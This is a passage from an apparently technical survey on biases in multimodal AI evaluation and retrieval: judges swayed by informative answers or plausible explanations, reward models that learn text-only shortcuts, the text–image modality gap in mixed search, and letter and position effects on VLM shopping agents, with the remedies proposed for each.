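Each judge had answered the question correctly in more than half of the cases it misjudged. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, so the true share is probably somewhat lower. The judges were better at spotting bad reasoning than a false description of the image. When Park and colleagues made versions with both the visual detail and the reasoning wrong, the judges rejected them more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over 10 points when only the visual detail was wrong.

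Newer models show the same gap on easy questions. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 judges accept or reject one answer at a time. On 70 easy questions, the judges' own answers were right 93.2% of the time on average, but they rejected only 84% of the deliberately wrong answers. They rejected 77% when a persuasive explanation accompanied the wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly by itself, but the explanations still lowered its rejection rate by 6.2 points.

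### Correcting the answers before comparing them

To help a judge that can answer the question but doesn't use its answer, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o answer first and then compare the candidates with its reply. This reduced informativeness bias but also lowered overall accuracy, because the judge began to reject correct details that its short reply had left out.

The proposed alternative, BIRCH, builds the reference from the candidate answers. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects what is wrong and removes claims that the image doesn't support. It then merges the corrected answers into one text, called the anchor, and compares the original candidates with it. If an answer identifies a plane as a Boeing 747 but the judge can't confirm this from the photo, the anchor describes "a commercial airliner". Correct details stay in the anchor, so the judge has no reason to penalize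 them. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge in per cent.

| Method | All pairs | More informative answer better | More informative answer worse | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Own answer first | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

On balanced data, BIRCH's accuracy would be (90.1 + 45.3)/2 = 67.7%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary judging. Extra computation alone doesn't explain this large improvement, since answering first also adds a step and did not help. But GPT-4o still got more than half of the misleading pairs wrong. Sometimes the anchor contained the error. In one case, the model left "5.2 million" uncorrected when the correct figure was 5,200 million. In other cases, the anchor was correct, but the judge still chose the more informative answer.

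BIRCH improved all eight judges on both benchmarks, by up to 9.8 points. The gains were smaller for models with weak vision, such as LLaVA-1.5-13B, which rose from 56.2% to 59.5%. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate judge without BIRCH, and BIRCH raised its accuracy from 67.6% to 73.4%. BIRCH also increased the time LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B took to judge a pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

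*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) prompts the judge to describe the images before it extracts the claims in each answer and checks them. With Qwen3-VL, before any further training, this raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on pairs of edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning about pictures. Each test had 500 pairs, so the second gain could easily be chance. After training with the same structure, the model reached 77.0% on the full benchmark, up from 58.5%. The training also used about 70,000 examples from similar tasks, so it is hard to tell how much the structure contributed.

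Park and colleagues instead trained judges to rank a correct answer first, an answer with a visual error second, and an answer with both a visual error and faulty reasoning last. Flex-Judge's accuracy on their altered answers rose from 76.6% to 85.7%, and the share of pairs it misranked despite answering correctly fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. On ordinary pairs labelled by people, with ties excluded, its accuracy rose only from 62.3% to 64.5%. The training seems to have worked best on errors like those in the training data.

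### Text-only shortcuts in reward models

Reward models can learn to do without the image during training. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, built reward models from InternVL2-8B by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score *r*. They trained the models on pairs of answers with the loss

L = −log σ(*r*(better answer) − *r*(worse answer)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

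The loss is 0.13 if the better answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 if it trails by 2. This formula doesn't require the score to depend on the image, so any feature that separates better from worse answers in the training data will reduce the loss.

Li and colleagues used three datasets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated the answers. POVID pairs good answers with bad ones made by adding false details to them, and RLHF-V pairs models' answers with versions that people corrected. Li and colleagues removed the images during training, testing or both, and tested each model on new pairs from the dataset it had trained on. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

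| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Without | Without | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| Without | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| With images | Without | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

A model trained and tested without images did almost as well as one given images in both stages. On POVID, it almost always identified the false description of an image without having the image.

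The likely reason is how the data were made. POVID's false details were often irrelevant to the question, so a model could learn to reject answers with irrelevant details. That rule still works on new POVID pairs because they contain the same clue, but other datasets have different clues, and some favor the opposite choice. The longer answer was better in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs but in 67.8% of RLHF-V's, so a preference for short answers learned from POVID would usually be wrong on RLHF-V. The reward model trained on POVID with images scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, below chance.

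Across the three models, average accuracy was 91.4% on familiar data and 68.1% on the other datasets. Increasing the training data from 3,000 to 79,000 VLFeedback instructions raised accuracy on the other two datasets only from 78.8% to 79.3%. Text-only models remained highly accurate on familiar data after the researchers balanced the lengths of better and worse answers, so length was only one of the shortcuts.

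To see whether models trained with images also relied on such shortcuts, Li and colleagues divided the unfamiliar test pairs by whether a text-only model ranked them correctly. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, because some of those pairs may be hard for any model, but the gap fits well with the small losses in the table.

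Their remedy is to train a text-only model alongside the main one and give each pair the weight

w = L_text / (L_text + L_main)

where the two losses are those of the text-only and the main model on that pair. If the text-only model has a loss of 0.9 and the main model 0.1, the weight is 0.9. If the text-only model finds the pair easy, with a loss of 0.05 against 0.45, the weight is 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on pairs for which the text is not enough. Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The text-only model is no longer needed after training, so the remedy does not slow down the ranking.

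Li and colleagues then had the reward models rank 64 answers to each question and kept the top one. GPT-4o graded the results. On the MM-Vet benchmark, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. Its score fell to 39.9 when the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V chose the answers, and rose to 44.5 when the reweighted version did. A developer could not have foreseen the drop from the ordinary model's accuracy on familiar pairs, which was 87.0%. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise reports that higher accuracy on preference benchmarks need not lead to better selection of a model's answers.

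### Judges newer than GPT-4o

Accuracy has risen with newer models. Kumar and colleagues list Multimodal RewardBench 2 scores of 59.7% for GPT-4o, 72.2% for GPT-5 and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the benchmark's visual reasoning pairs, the three score 51.9%, 70.2% and 79.5%. These scores don't measure how much the judges use the pictures, but two studies from 2026 tested this by changing the pictures.

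In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had judges score single answers from 1 to 10, then blacked out the image, or replaced the image or the question with an unrelated one. They measured the fall in the score as a share of the largest possible fall, so a drop from 9 to 5 gives (9 − 5)/(9 − 1) = 0.5.

| Judge | Image blacked out | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
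| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.99 |

The unrelated image is a better test than the black one, since a judge might reasonably not penalize an answer when the image is entirely black. GPT-5.1 always detected when an answer didn't fit the question, but it lowered its score by less than a third of the possible amount when the answer didn't fit the image. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered theirs almost as far as they could, so not all strong judges neglect the image. However, these are scores for single answers, and a judge that lowered both scores in a pair equally would still rank the answers in the same order.

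*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) applies a finer test to nine judges. It inserts a false visual claim into a chain of reasoning, then edits the image slightly so that the claim becomes true. The score is the share of verdicts that change after the edit, minus the share that change when the image is only re-encoded. A judge that ignores the image scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On average over four datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.70, GPT-4o 0.43 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.20. GPT-4o's verdicts thus followed the image much more often than one would expect from its image reliance score.

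A low score in this test can also mean that the judge didn't notice the edit. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision scored 0.00, yet with the original pictures it always preferred the correct reasoning to the version with the false claim. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend reporting both results. Gemini 3.5 Flash again did best on the second measure, preferring the correct reasoning in 87% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. Two of the four datasets had only 16 and 22 questions, so small differences between judges mean little.

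Newer judges still seem to favour longer and fuller answers, although none of these tests repeats Zou and colleagues' split by informativeness. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked judges to choose between a model's critique of a photograph and a person's. Cutting the model's critiques from 50–150 words to 30–60 reduced how often judges chose them, by 18.8 points for GPT-4o, 12.4 for GPT-5.5, 7.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 6.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The shorter critiques also contained less information, so these drops combine the effects of length and informativeness. Judges can also favour their own writing. In *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark on assistance for visually impaired people, GPT-5.4 was the most accurate judge but chose its own response over the reference response 94.2% of the time.

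Explanations also affect some of the newest judges. In the main experiment by Cai and colleagues, adding a plain explanation reduced the average rejection rate for wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7%. The rate fell from 35.4% to 27.1% for GPT-5.4 but rose for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. The judges were still using the images, because blank images made most of them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Compared with explanations alone, judges rejected 13% more wrong answers when asked to answer the question first and 25% more when told to be conservative, though the effects varied between models.

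With explanations, judges also rejected fewer correct answers (12.6% instead of 23.3%), and their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. Explanations may therefore do little harm to a ranking when both answers have one, since judges become more likely to accept both. The risk is greater when only the wrong answer has one.

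## Text and image candidates competing in one list

The judges in these tests compared one text with another. A search engine may instead have to rank a paragraph, a photo and an illustrated page in a single list. Its scores must then share a common scale, so that a photo with a score of 0.5 is as relevant as a paragraph with a score of 0.5. An error that lowers every photo's score equally doesn't change the order of a list of photos, but in a mixed list it puts photos behind less relevant texts. This modality preference differs from the recommenders' reliance on text, because every item they ranked had both a photo and a description.

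### Why training does not ensure a common scale

Most retrievers learn by contrastive training. For each query, the model scores one relevant candidate and several irrelevant ones. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is

L = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s_d/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the score of the relevant candidate, and the sum runs over all candidates d, including the relevant one. The temperature τ sets how strongly a difference in score affects the probability.

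Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, work out what happens when all the candidates in the sum have the same modality. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum by exp(c/τ), which cancels:

exp((s⁺ + c)/τ) / Σ exp((s_d + c)/τ) = exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s_d/τ)

Suppose a relevant photo scores 0.50, an irrelevant one scores 0.30, and the temperature τ is 0.1. The relevant photo gets a probability of 0.88. If both scores drop by 0.15, to 0.35 and 0.15, the probability is still 0.88 and the loss doesn't change. Training therefore doesn't correct photo scores that are all too low compared with text scores. Using equal numbers of text and image examples doesn't help if each modality has its own softmax. CLIP is trained this way, with images competing against other images and captions against other captions.

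In CLIP and similar models, image vectors and text vectors also form two separate clusters, even when a photo and its caption have the same content. Researchers call this the modality gap and disagree about its cause. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) proposes that the training loss creates the gap. In CLIP's training, the irrelevant candidates always come from the opposite modality to the query, so the model can reduce its loss partly by moving the two clusters apart. The paper suggests drawing irrelevant candidates from both modalities. Other explanations include the model's random starting point and captions containing less information than their images.

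Image and text scores can differ in spread as well as by a constant offset. If image scores run from 0.3 to 0.5 and text scores from 0.1 to 0.7, the best texts will outrank the best images even if the two averages are equal. *e5-omni* (2026) deals with this by learning a separate temperature for each modality during training.

### When a text bonus reverses the order

In February 2026, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, gave an exact condition for a reversal. They split the query's vector into a content part and a modality part at right angles to each other. Each candidate's score is then the sum of a content score and a modality score, apart from a scaling factor that is the same for all candidates. For two candidates i and j, let Δc be i's content score minus j's, and let Δm be the same difference for the modality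 scores. The modality part reverses the order that content alone would give exactly when

Δc × (Δc + Δm) < 0

This means that the two differences have opposite signs and the modality difference is the larger one.

Suppose a relevant photo has a content score of 0.50, and an irrelevant paragraph has a content score of 0.40 plus a bonus of 0.15 for being text. Then Δc is 0.10 and Δm is −0.15, so the product Δc × (Δc + Δm) is 0.10 × (−0.05) = −0.005. The order flips, and the paragraph ranks first with 0.55. With a bonus of 0.08, the paragraph would score only 0.48 and the photo would stay ahead. If both candidates were paragraphs, both would get the bonus, so Δm would be zero and a bonus of any size would leave their order unchanged. A retriever can therefore do very well on a collection with one modality and badly on a mixed one.

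Large collections make such flips more likely. With a text bonus of 0.15, a photo with a content score of 0.50 ranks above every irrelevant text only if all of those texts have content scores below 0.35.

The bonus also varies from item to item. Dhimoïla and colleagues broke down the vectors of six models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, into learned features. Most features responded to both images and text, but a few strong ones responded to only one of them and accounted for much of the gap. Some of these acted almost like a constant, but others, such as a feature for badly cropped images, depended on the item. All six models encode images and text separately, so these findings may not apply to retrievers built on a single VLM.

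### The same documents as text, images or both

Researchers can measure modality preference by changing the form of documents while keeping their content. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced a growing share of the documents in text collections with screenshots of the same text. CLIP's NDCG@10 was 0.22 when all documents were text and 0.36 when all were screenshots, but 0.02 when 99% were screenshots. In a collection of 4,000 documents, the remaining 1% would be 40 texts, enough to fill the top ten for every query.

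Li and colleagues then simulated a retriever that gives every screenshot a score of zero. The simulated curve closely matched CLIP's, so CLIP ranked items in a mixed collection almost as if it put all screenshots last.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with newer retrievers and real visual documents: charts from ChartQA and slides from SlideVQA. A large Qwen model wrote a detailed description and a short summary of each document. Each document could appear as text (the description), as an image (the original) or as both (the image with the summary). The researchers chose one version of each document at random in set proportions, which they varied while keeping the same documents in the collection.

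As text replaced images in the collection, NDCG@10 fell sharply, then rose again as the collection approached pure text. This V-shaped pattern appeared in both CLIP-type models and retrievers built on VLMs, including Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B and 8B. Documents that combined image and text did not cause such a drop, and adding more of them made the drop smaller.

Results for mixed lists fall below those for both all-image and all-text lists, which is strong evidence that scores for the two forms are not comparable. The text versions could be easier to find because the generated descriptions may state in words what a chart only shows, but that would make results rise steadily as text replaced images.

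In another experiment, Sun and colleagues kept all the relevant documents as images and added irrelevant material from Wikipedia. Adding irrelevant images reduced retrieval performance only a little, while adding the same number of irrelevant texts reduced it sharply, and the difference widened as they added more. The added images and texts may have differed in more than form, so it also helps to know how often an irrelevant but similar text scores higher than the relevant document. For the retriever UniME-Phi3.5, this happened for 52.6% of queries when the relevant document was an image and for 18.8% when it was text. For Jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small, the figures were 53.2% and 12.8%.

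All the queries in these experiments were text, so some of the preference for text may be a preference for candidates in the same form as the query. Li and colleagues describe CLIP's bias this way. If they are right, the bias could reverse when a shopper searches with a photo, and irrelevant photos could rank above relevant descriptions.

An average over all queries can hide poor image retrieval when most of the correct items are texts. *MiMIC* (2026) reports results separately for queries whose correct item is a text and those whose correct item is an image, in a mixed collection based on the question-answering dataset WebQA. The retriever VISTA* had a top-20 recall of 82.9% for texts but only 5.1% for images, so a reranker given those 20 candidates would miss nearly all the correct images. MiMIC, the retriever the paper proposes, reached 80.2% for texts and 59.4% for images.

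### A large fall in a merged pool

Sun and colleagues also tested the retrievers on six sets of visual documents. In the original setting, each set was a separate collection of images. In the mixed setting, the researchers converted each set to a mixture of text, images and text-image combinations, and merged all six into one pool. The table gives the average NDCG@10, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Retriever | Original image collections | Mixed and merged pool | Change |
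|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 83.47 | 47.17 | −36.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.59 | 40.12 | −37.47 |
| Jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small | 77.39 | 61.91 | −15.48 |
| UniME-Phi3.5-V-4.2B | 67.30 | 57.35 | −9.95 |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 48.07 | 9.19 | −38.88 |

Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B was the best of these models on the original collections, but two smaller ones did better in the mixed pool. It lost almost as many points as the 2B version, so its larger size did little to reduce the drop.

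The fall from 83.47 to 47.17 reflects more than modality preference, because merging six collections gives every query many more irrelevant candidates, and a larger pool is harder to search even when all its documents have the same form. The V-shaped curve doesn't have this problem because the collection stays the same size. Pool size probably doesn't explain most of the fall, though, since UniME lost only about 10 points in the same pool. Converting documents to text also made some of them easier to find. Jina-CLIP-v2, for example, rose from 37.00 to 45.53 on ChartQA despite the larger pool. Comparing models in the same mixed pool is therefore more informative than comparing one model's scores across the two settings.

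### Training all forms in one softmax

The derivation above also suggests a remedy. If text and image candidates share one softmax, a constant added only to the text scores no longer cancels. Sun and colleagues use this in Trident, a training method that gives each query three relevant candidates: the text, image and combined versions of the same document. The loss is

L = −⅓ Σ_p log [exp(s_p/τ) / Z]

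where p runs over the three versions, and Z is the sum of exp(s/τ) over these versions and all the irrelevant candidates, whatever their form. The same loss can be written as

L = −log ρ + D(u‖r) + log 3

Here ρ is the total probability of the three relevant versions, and r gives each version's share of ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(u‖r) measures how far these shares are from equal shares u, and is zero when they are equal. The first term reflects relevance, because it falls as the relevant versions gain probability from the irrelevant candidates. The second reflects balance between the forms, and the last is a constant.

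Suppose the text version gets a probability of 0.60, the image 0.10 and the combined version 0.20, which leaves 0.10 for irrelevant candidates. Then ρ is 0.90 and the relevance term is 0.11. The versions' shares of ρ are 0.67, 0.11 and 0.22, so the balance term is 0.27. If each version had a probability of 0.30 instead, the relevance term would still be 0.11, but the balance term would be zero. With the relevance term alone, a model could do well by matching text and neglecting images.

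The loss raises a relevant version's score when its probability is below one third and lowers it when its probability is above one third. In the example, the image's score would rise and the text's would fall. Training also lowers the score of every irrelevant candidate in proportion to its probability, so it lowers high-scoring irrelevant texts the most.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct in this way on about 41,000 document questions. In the mixed pool, it scored 73.90, compared with 40.12 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, which has the same base model, and 47.17 for the larger 8B retriever. On the original image collections, it averaged 80.51, compared with 77.59 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B. After training, an irrelevant text outscored the relevant document for 11.8% of queries when that document was an image and for 10.4% when it was text, so the difference between the two forms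 had almost disappeared.

A version trained on the same three forms without the shared softmax scored 66.36, so the new loss accounts for 7.5 points of the 33.8-point gain. The other 26.2 points came with the training data, which are balanced across forms and similar to the test documents. Familiarity with such documents probably doesn't explain most of those points, because the version without the shared softmax did no better than Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B on the original image collections (77.36 against 77.59). Training a version on the same documents as images only would test this more directly.

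Trident doesn't require the three forms to have identical scores. When Sun and colleagues strongly penalized differences between the scores, the scores became slightly more equal, but the final NDCG@10 was slightly lower. If a chart contains evidence that its description leaves out, the chart should score higher for a query about that evidence. A faithful ranking needs to remove only the advantage that an item gets from its form.

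### Correcting the vectors after training

Li and colleagues' method, GR-CLIP, needs no new training. It computes the average of all text vectors and the average of all image vectors, and subtracts from each item's vector the average for its modality:

e′_text = e_text − mean(e_text)  and  e′_image = e_image − mean(e_image)

If all texts contain the same extra component, their average contains it too, so subtracting the average removes it. This also helps with items that have both a photo and a description. CLIP-type systems often represent such items with a weighted average of the two vectors, and the gap can make this average worse than either vector alone.

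Li and colleagues report that GR-CLIP beat CLIP by up to 26 points in NDCG@10 on MixBench, their benchmark of mixed collections. It also beat VLM2Vec, a retriever built on a VLM, by 4 points with 75 times less computation. Sun and colleagues later compared GR-CLIP with Trident in the same mixed pools. They also trained a second version of Trident for natural images, on 170,000 other examples. The table gives average NDCG@10.

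| Retriever | Six document sets | Four natural-image sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 9.19 | 37.98 |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 with GR-CLIP | 36.01 | 60.62 |
| Jina-CLIP-v2 | 42.68 | 56.43 |
| Jina-CLIP-v2 with GR-CLIP | 47.79 | 64.06 |
| Jina-CLIP-v2 trained with Trident | 55.51 | 70.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 40.12 | 73.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B trained with Trident | 73.90 | 76.78 |

GR-CLIP greatly improves CLIP with very little extra computation. On Jina-CLIP-v2, the only model tested with both remedies, GR-CLIP achieves about 40% of Trident's gain on documents and a little over half of it on natural images.

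Li and colleagues found that GR-CLIP flattened the curve for mixed collections, while Sun and colleagues found that it made the valley shallower but did not remove it. One likely reason the valley remained is that the bonus varies between items. In the earlier example, the photo has a content score of 0.50 and the paragraph has 0.40. If every text gets a bonus of 0.15, subtracting the average bonus puts the photo back in first place. But if this paragraph's bonus is 0.28 and the average is 0.15, the paragraph still scores 0.53 after the subtraction and ranks above the photo.

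The averages also have to come from suitable data. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the same kind of correction with averages from LAION, a large set of captioned web images. On LAION itself, the distance between the centres of the two clusters fell from 0.77 to 0.01, on average over the six models. On COCO, a set of captioned everyday photos, the LAION averages only halved the distance, from 0.86 to 0.43. This is less of a problem for a shop, which can compute averages from its own catalogue, than for a search engine that covers unfamiliar material.

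The results on natural images are more relevant to product photos than the results on charts and scanned pages. On the four natural-image sets, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B scored 73.67 in the mixed pool, and Trident's version scored only 3.1 points higher. On one of those sets, OVEN, Trident's version scored 7.4 points lower. A current retriever's modality preference may therefore harm product search less than the large losses on documents suggest, although none of these sets is a shop's catalogue.

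### Whether rerankers repair the problem

A reranker processes the query and the candidate together, so it doesn't depend on the distance between two separately computed vectors. Yes/no training also gives the scores a fixed reference point, so shifting every image's score by a constant changes the loss, which it doesn't in contrastive training within one modality. If z is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit, the loss for a relevant candidate is −log σ(z), where σ is the same function as in the reward models' loss. Lowering every image's z from 2 to 1 raises the loss on relevant images from 0.13 to 0.31.

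However, the reference point is only as reliable as the training data. Suppose one in five text candidates in the training data is relevant, but only one in 17 image candidates. When the model has no other evidence, it will learn to score texts at about 0.20 and images at about 0.06. These scores are correct for the training data but would amount to a modality preference in a list where texts and images are equally likely to be relevant.

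*Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?* (Dai, Zhang et al., 2025), the most extensive comparison of the two training methods, does not test how models rank text and image candidates in the same list. It introduces MRB, a multimodal reranking benchmark with 40 datasets. The candidates are texts in some datasets, images in others, and items with both in the rest. In a controlled comparison, yes/no training scored 58.09 on average and contrastive training 56.40. The paper's largest reranker, GMR-7B, scored 61.08 for text queries with text candidates and 61.18 for text queries with image candidates. Because each dataset contains only one form of candidate, these similar scores cannot show whether GMR-7B would favor text or images if they competed. Adding 0.3 to the relevance score of every text candidate would not change its MRB results, since the order within each dataset would stay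 the same.

*UniRank* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real test. For each question about a scientific paper, the reranker has to order the paper's paragraphs, figures and tables. UniRank starts from Qwen3-VL-8B and learns yes/no judgements from such questions. Further training concentrates on irrelevant candidates that the model had ranked highly. The table shows how often a correct item came first.

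| System | Form of the candidates | Correct item first |
|---|---|---|
| ColQwen, first stage only | Original layout | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Reranker-8B | Text and images | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | Images converted to descriptions | 35.6% |
| MM-R5 | Everything as images | 51.1% |
| UniRank | Text and images | 60.0% |

The general-purpose Qwen3-VL-Reranker did slightly worse than the retriever whose results it reordered, so processing the query together with each candidate does not guarantee a better mixed ranking. UniRank's training on similar papers made a large difference, and without the second training stage it scored only 46.7%.

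These differences come from few queries. Yang and colleagues list 386 test queries, but every recall figure in their main comparison is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests that the scores come from about 45 queries. If so, the Qwen reranker was two queries behind the first stage, and UniRank was four ahead of MM-R5. The scores also combine questions answered by a paragraph with those answered by a figure, so UniRank may have improved by judging relevance better within each form. Their other task, a search for similar design patents, doesn't test text candidates against image candidates because each patent has both.

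MM-R5 and the text-only reranker avoid competition between text and images by converting every candidate to one form. But storing everything as images took 83.5 GB, compared with 12.1 GB for the original forms, and a text description can omit the detail the query asks about.

In the single-choice format, text and image candidates share a softmax, as in Trident, although their positions in the prompt can also affect the choice. Training on text alone may still help with some kinds of candidates more than others. Liu and colleagues found that training a model on text-only decisions improved its reranking of document pages on all eight datasets of the ViDoRe V3 benchmark, by an average of 1.09 points of NDCG@10. The training made no clear difference for natural images. They suggest that document pages benefit because pages are mostly text shown as an image.

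A researcher could test a reranker directly with Sun and colleagues' documents by switching one candidate from text to image, keeping the others the same, and recording how that candidate's score and rank change. To separate a preference for text or images from a real difference in content, the researcher would also switch irrelevant candidates, which should stay at the bottom in either form.

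## Effects of position, label and question format

Even when all the candidates have the same form, it is hard to tell from a single choice why a model made it. Suppose a VLM sees a shelf of twelve products labelled A to L and picks A, in the top left corner. It may have chosen A because of the product, its position in the image or the letter. If the letters always run from top left to bottom right, shuffling the products and repeating the question still can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the position, because A is always in the top left corner.

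### Twelve products in every place

In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) built a benchmark called ShelfSight to separate the three causes. Each computer-generated image shows a shelf unit with twelve products from one of 24 retail categories, three on each of four shelves. The model plays a shopper looking for, say, "a soft drink" and must give the letter of the one product it puts in its basket.

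The products move according to a Latin square, a set of twelve arrangements in which every product stands exactly once in every place. The letters run in reading order, with A at the top left, in reverse order, with A at the bottom right, or in random order. Kim and colleagues then fit a conditional logit model to the answers:

P(j) = exp(α_j + γ_j + δ_j) / Σ_k exp(α_k + γ_k + δ_k)

Here α_j is the effect of option j's letter, γ_j the effect of its position and δ_j the effect of the product. This is the softmax of the single-choice format with each logit split into three parts. If the letters appeared only in reading order, the split between letter and position effects would be arbitrary, because adding 1 to every letter effect in the top row and subtracting 1 from every position effect in that row would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Reverse order puts the same letters in the bottom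 row, so this change would alter the predictions there.

The formula assumes that the three effects add up. Kim and colleagues tested this by predicting answers they had left out of the fit. The predictions barely improved when the position effect could vary with the order of the letters, or the letter effect with the shelf, and they got worse for two of the five models.

### The letter A and the top of the image

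The table shows results for three commercially hosted models, which answered without reasoning first. The letter effect compares A with an average letter in the same position.

| Chooser | Letter A, log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Top shelf against bottom, log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.84 | 2.3 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.24 | 3.5 | 1.18 | 3.3 |
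| GPT-6 Luna | 2.17 | 8.8 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| People | – | – | 0.11 | 1.1 |

An advantage of 2.17 log-odds multiplies the odds by exp(2.17) = 8.8. For a product with one chance in twelve, this raises the odds from 1 to 11 to 8.8 to 11, a probability of 44%. Moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top has a smaller effect of 0.66 log-odds, which raises a probability of one in twelve to 15%. The human figure of 0.11 would raise it to only 9%.

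The comparison with people is rough. The human figure comes from a study in which 348 shoppers chose from life-size shelf photographs. Products on the bottom shelf got 7.9% of choices and those on the top shelf got 8.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Luna's top-shelf effect is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.55.

Most of the letter effect comes from the letter A itself, not from being the first label. When the labels ran from M to X, the letter M gained only 0.05 to 0.69 log-odds, compared with 0.77 to 2.39 for A on the same shelves. A developer could therefore weaken the effect by avoiding the letter A. Removing the letters and asking for the product's name doesn't remove the position effect, since the hosted models still favoured the top shelf by 0.72 to 1.75.

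This preference depends mostly on position in the image rather than on the physical shelf, which suggests that the models are not simply imitating human shoppers. Kim and colleagues turned the pictures upside down, mirrored them and rotated them, always keeping the letters upright. In a joint fit, Claude Haiku 5.5 favoured the top of the image by 1.28 and the physical top shelf by −0.03, and Qwen3.8-Flash favoured them by 0.86 and 0.10. The result for GPT-6 Luna was less clear, at 0.55 and 0.34.

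The order of a text list has a similar effect on two of the models. When the same shelves were listed as lines of text, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna favoured the top shelf by more than one log-odds unit if it came first, but not if it came last.

The direction of the position effect can change with the type of picture. On real shelf photos, GPT-6 Luna favoured products in the lower part of the image by 1.54, and still did so when the researchers painted the labelled products grey. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a valid answer on fewer than one in five real photos, so its position effect there is unknown.

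Letters and positions can affect a model's choices almost as much as the products do. For GPT-6 Luna, a statistical model with only product effects gave the left-out answers an average probability (geometric mean) of 13%, and one with only letter and position effects gave them 12%. Using all three effects raised this to 23%, compared with 8% by chance. For Claude Haiku 5.5, products alone gave 17%, and letters and positions alone gave 9%. The choices of Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small open model, depended almost entirely on letters and positions.

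### Position on a shop's web page

Shopping agents show similar effects without letter labels. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave VLM agents a screenshot of a mock web shop with eight products in two rows of four. They told the agent to buy a good product for a typical person and to explain its reasoning first. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 pages with random product positions and random changes to prices, ratings and review counts.

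They also fitted a conditional logit model, in which the top row gained 1.22 log-odds over the bottom row for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Column preferences differed, with GPT-4.1 favouring the far left, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right half. For eight otherwise identical listings, the fitted model predicts that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time at the bottom right and about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

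If a product moved up to the top row, its seller could roughly double the price and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would still select it as often as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only about 17%.

Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced the effect. Position effects also persisted when the agents received a ranked text list with no images, so they don't come only from how a model processes a screenshot. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A small update reversed the bias of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured the bottom row in preview and the top row after its official release. A correction based on the preview would have made the released model's bias worse.

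### Clear needs and close calls

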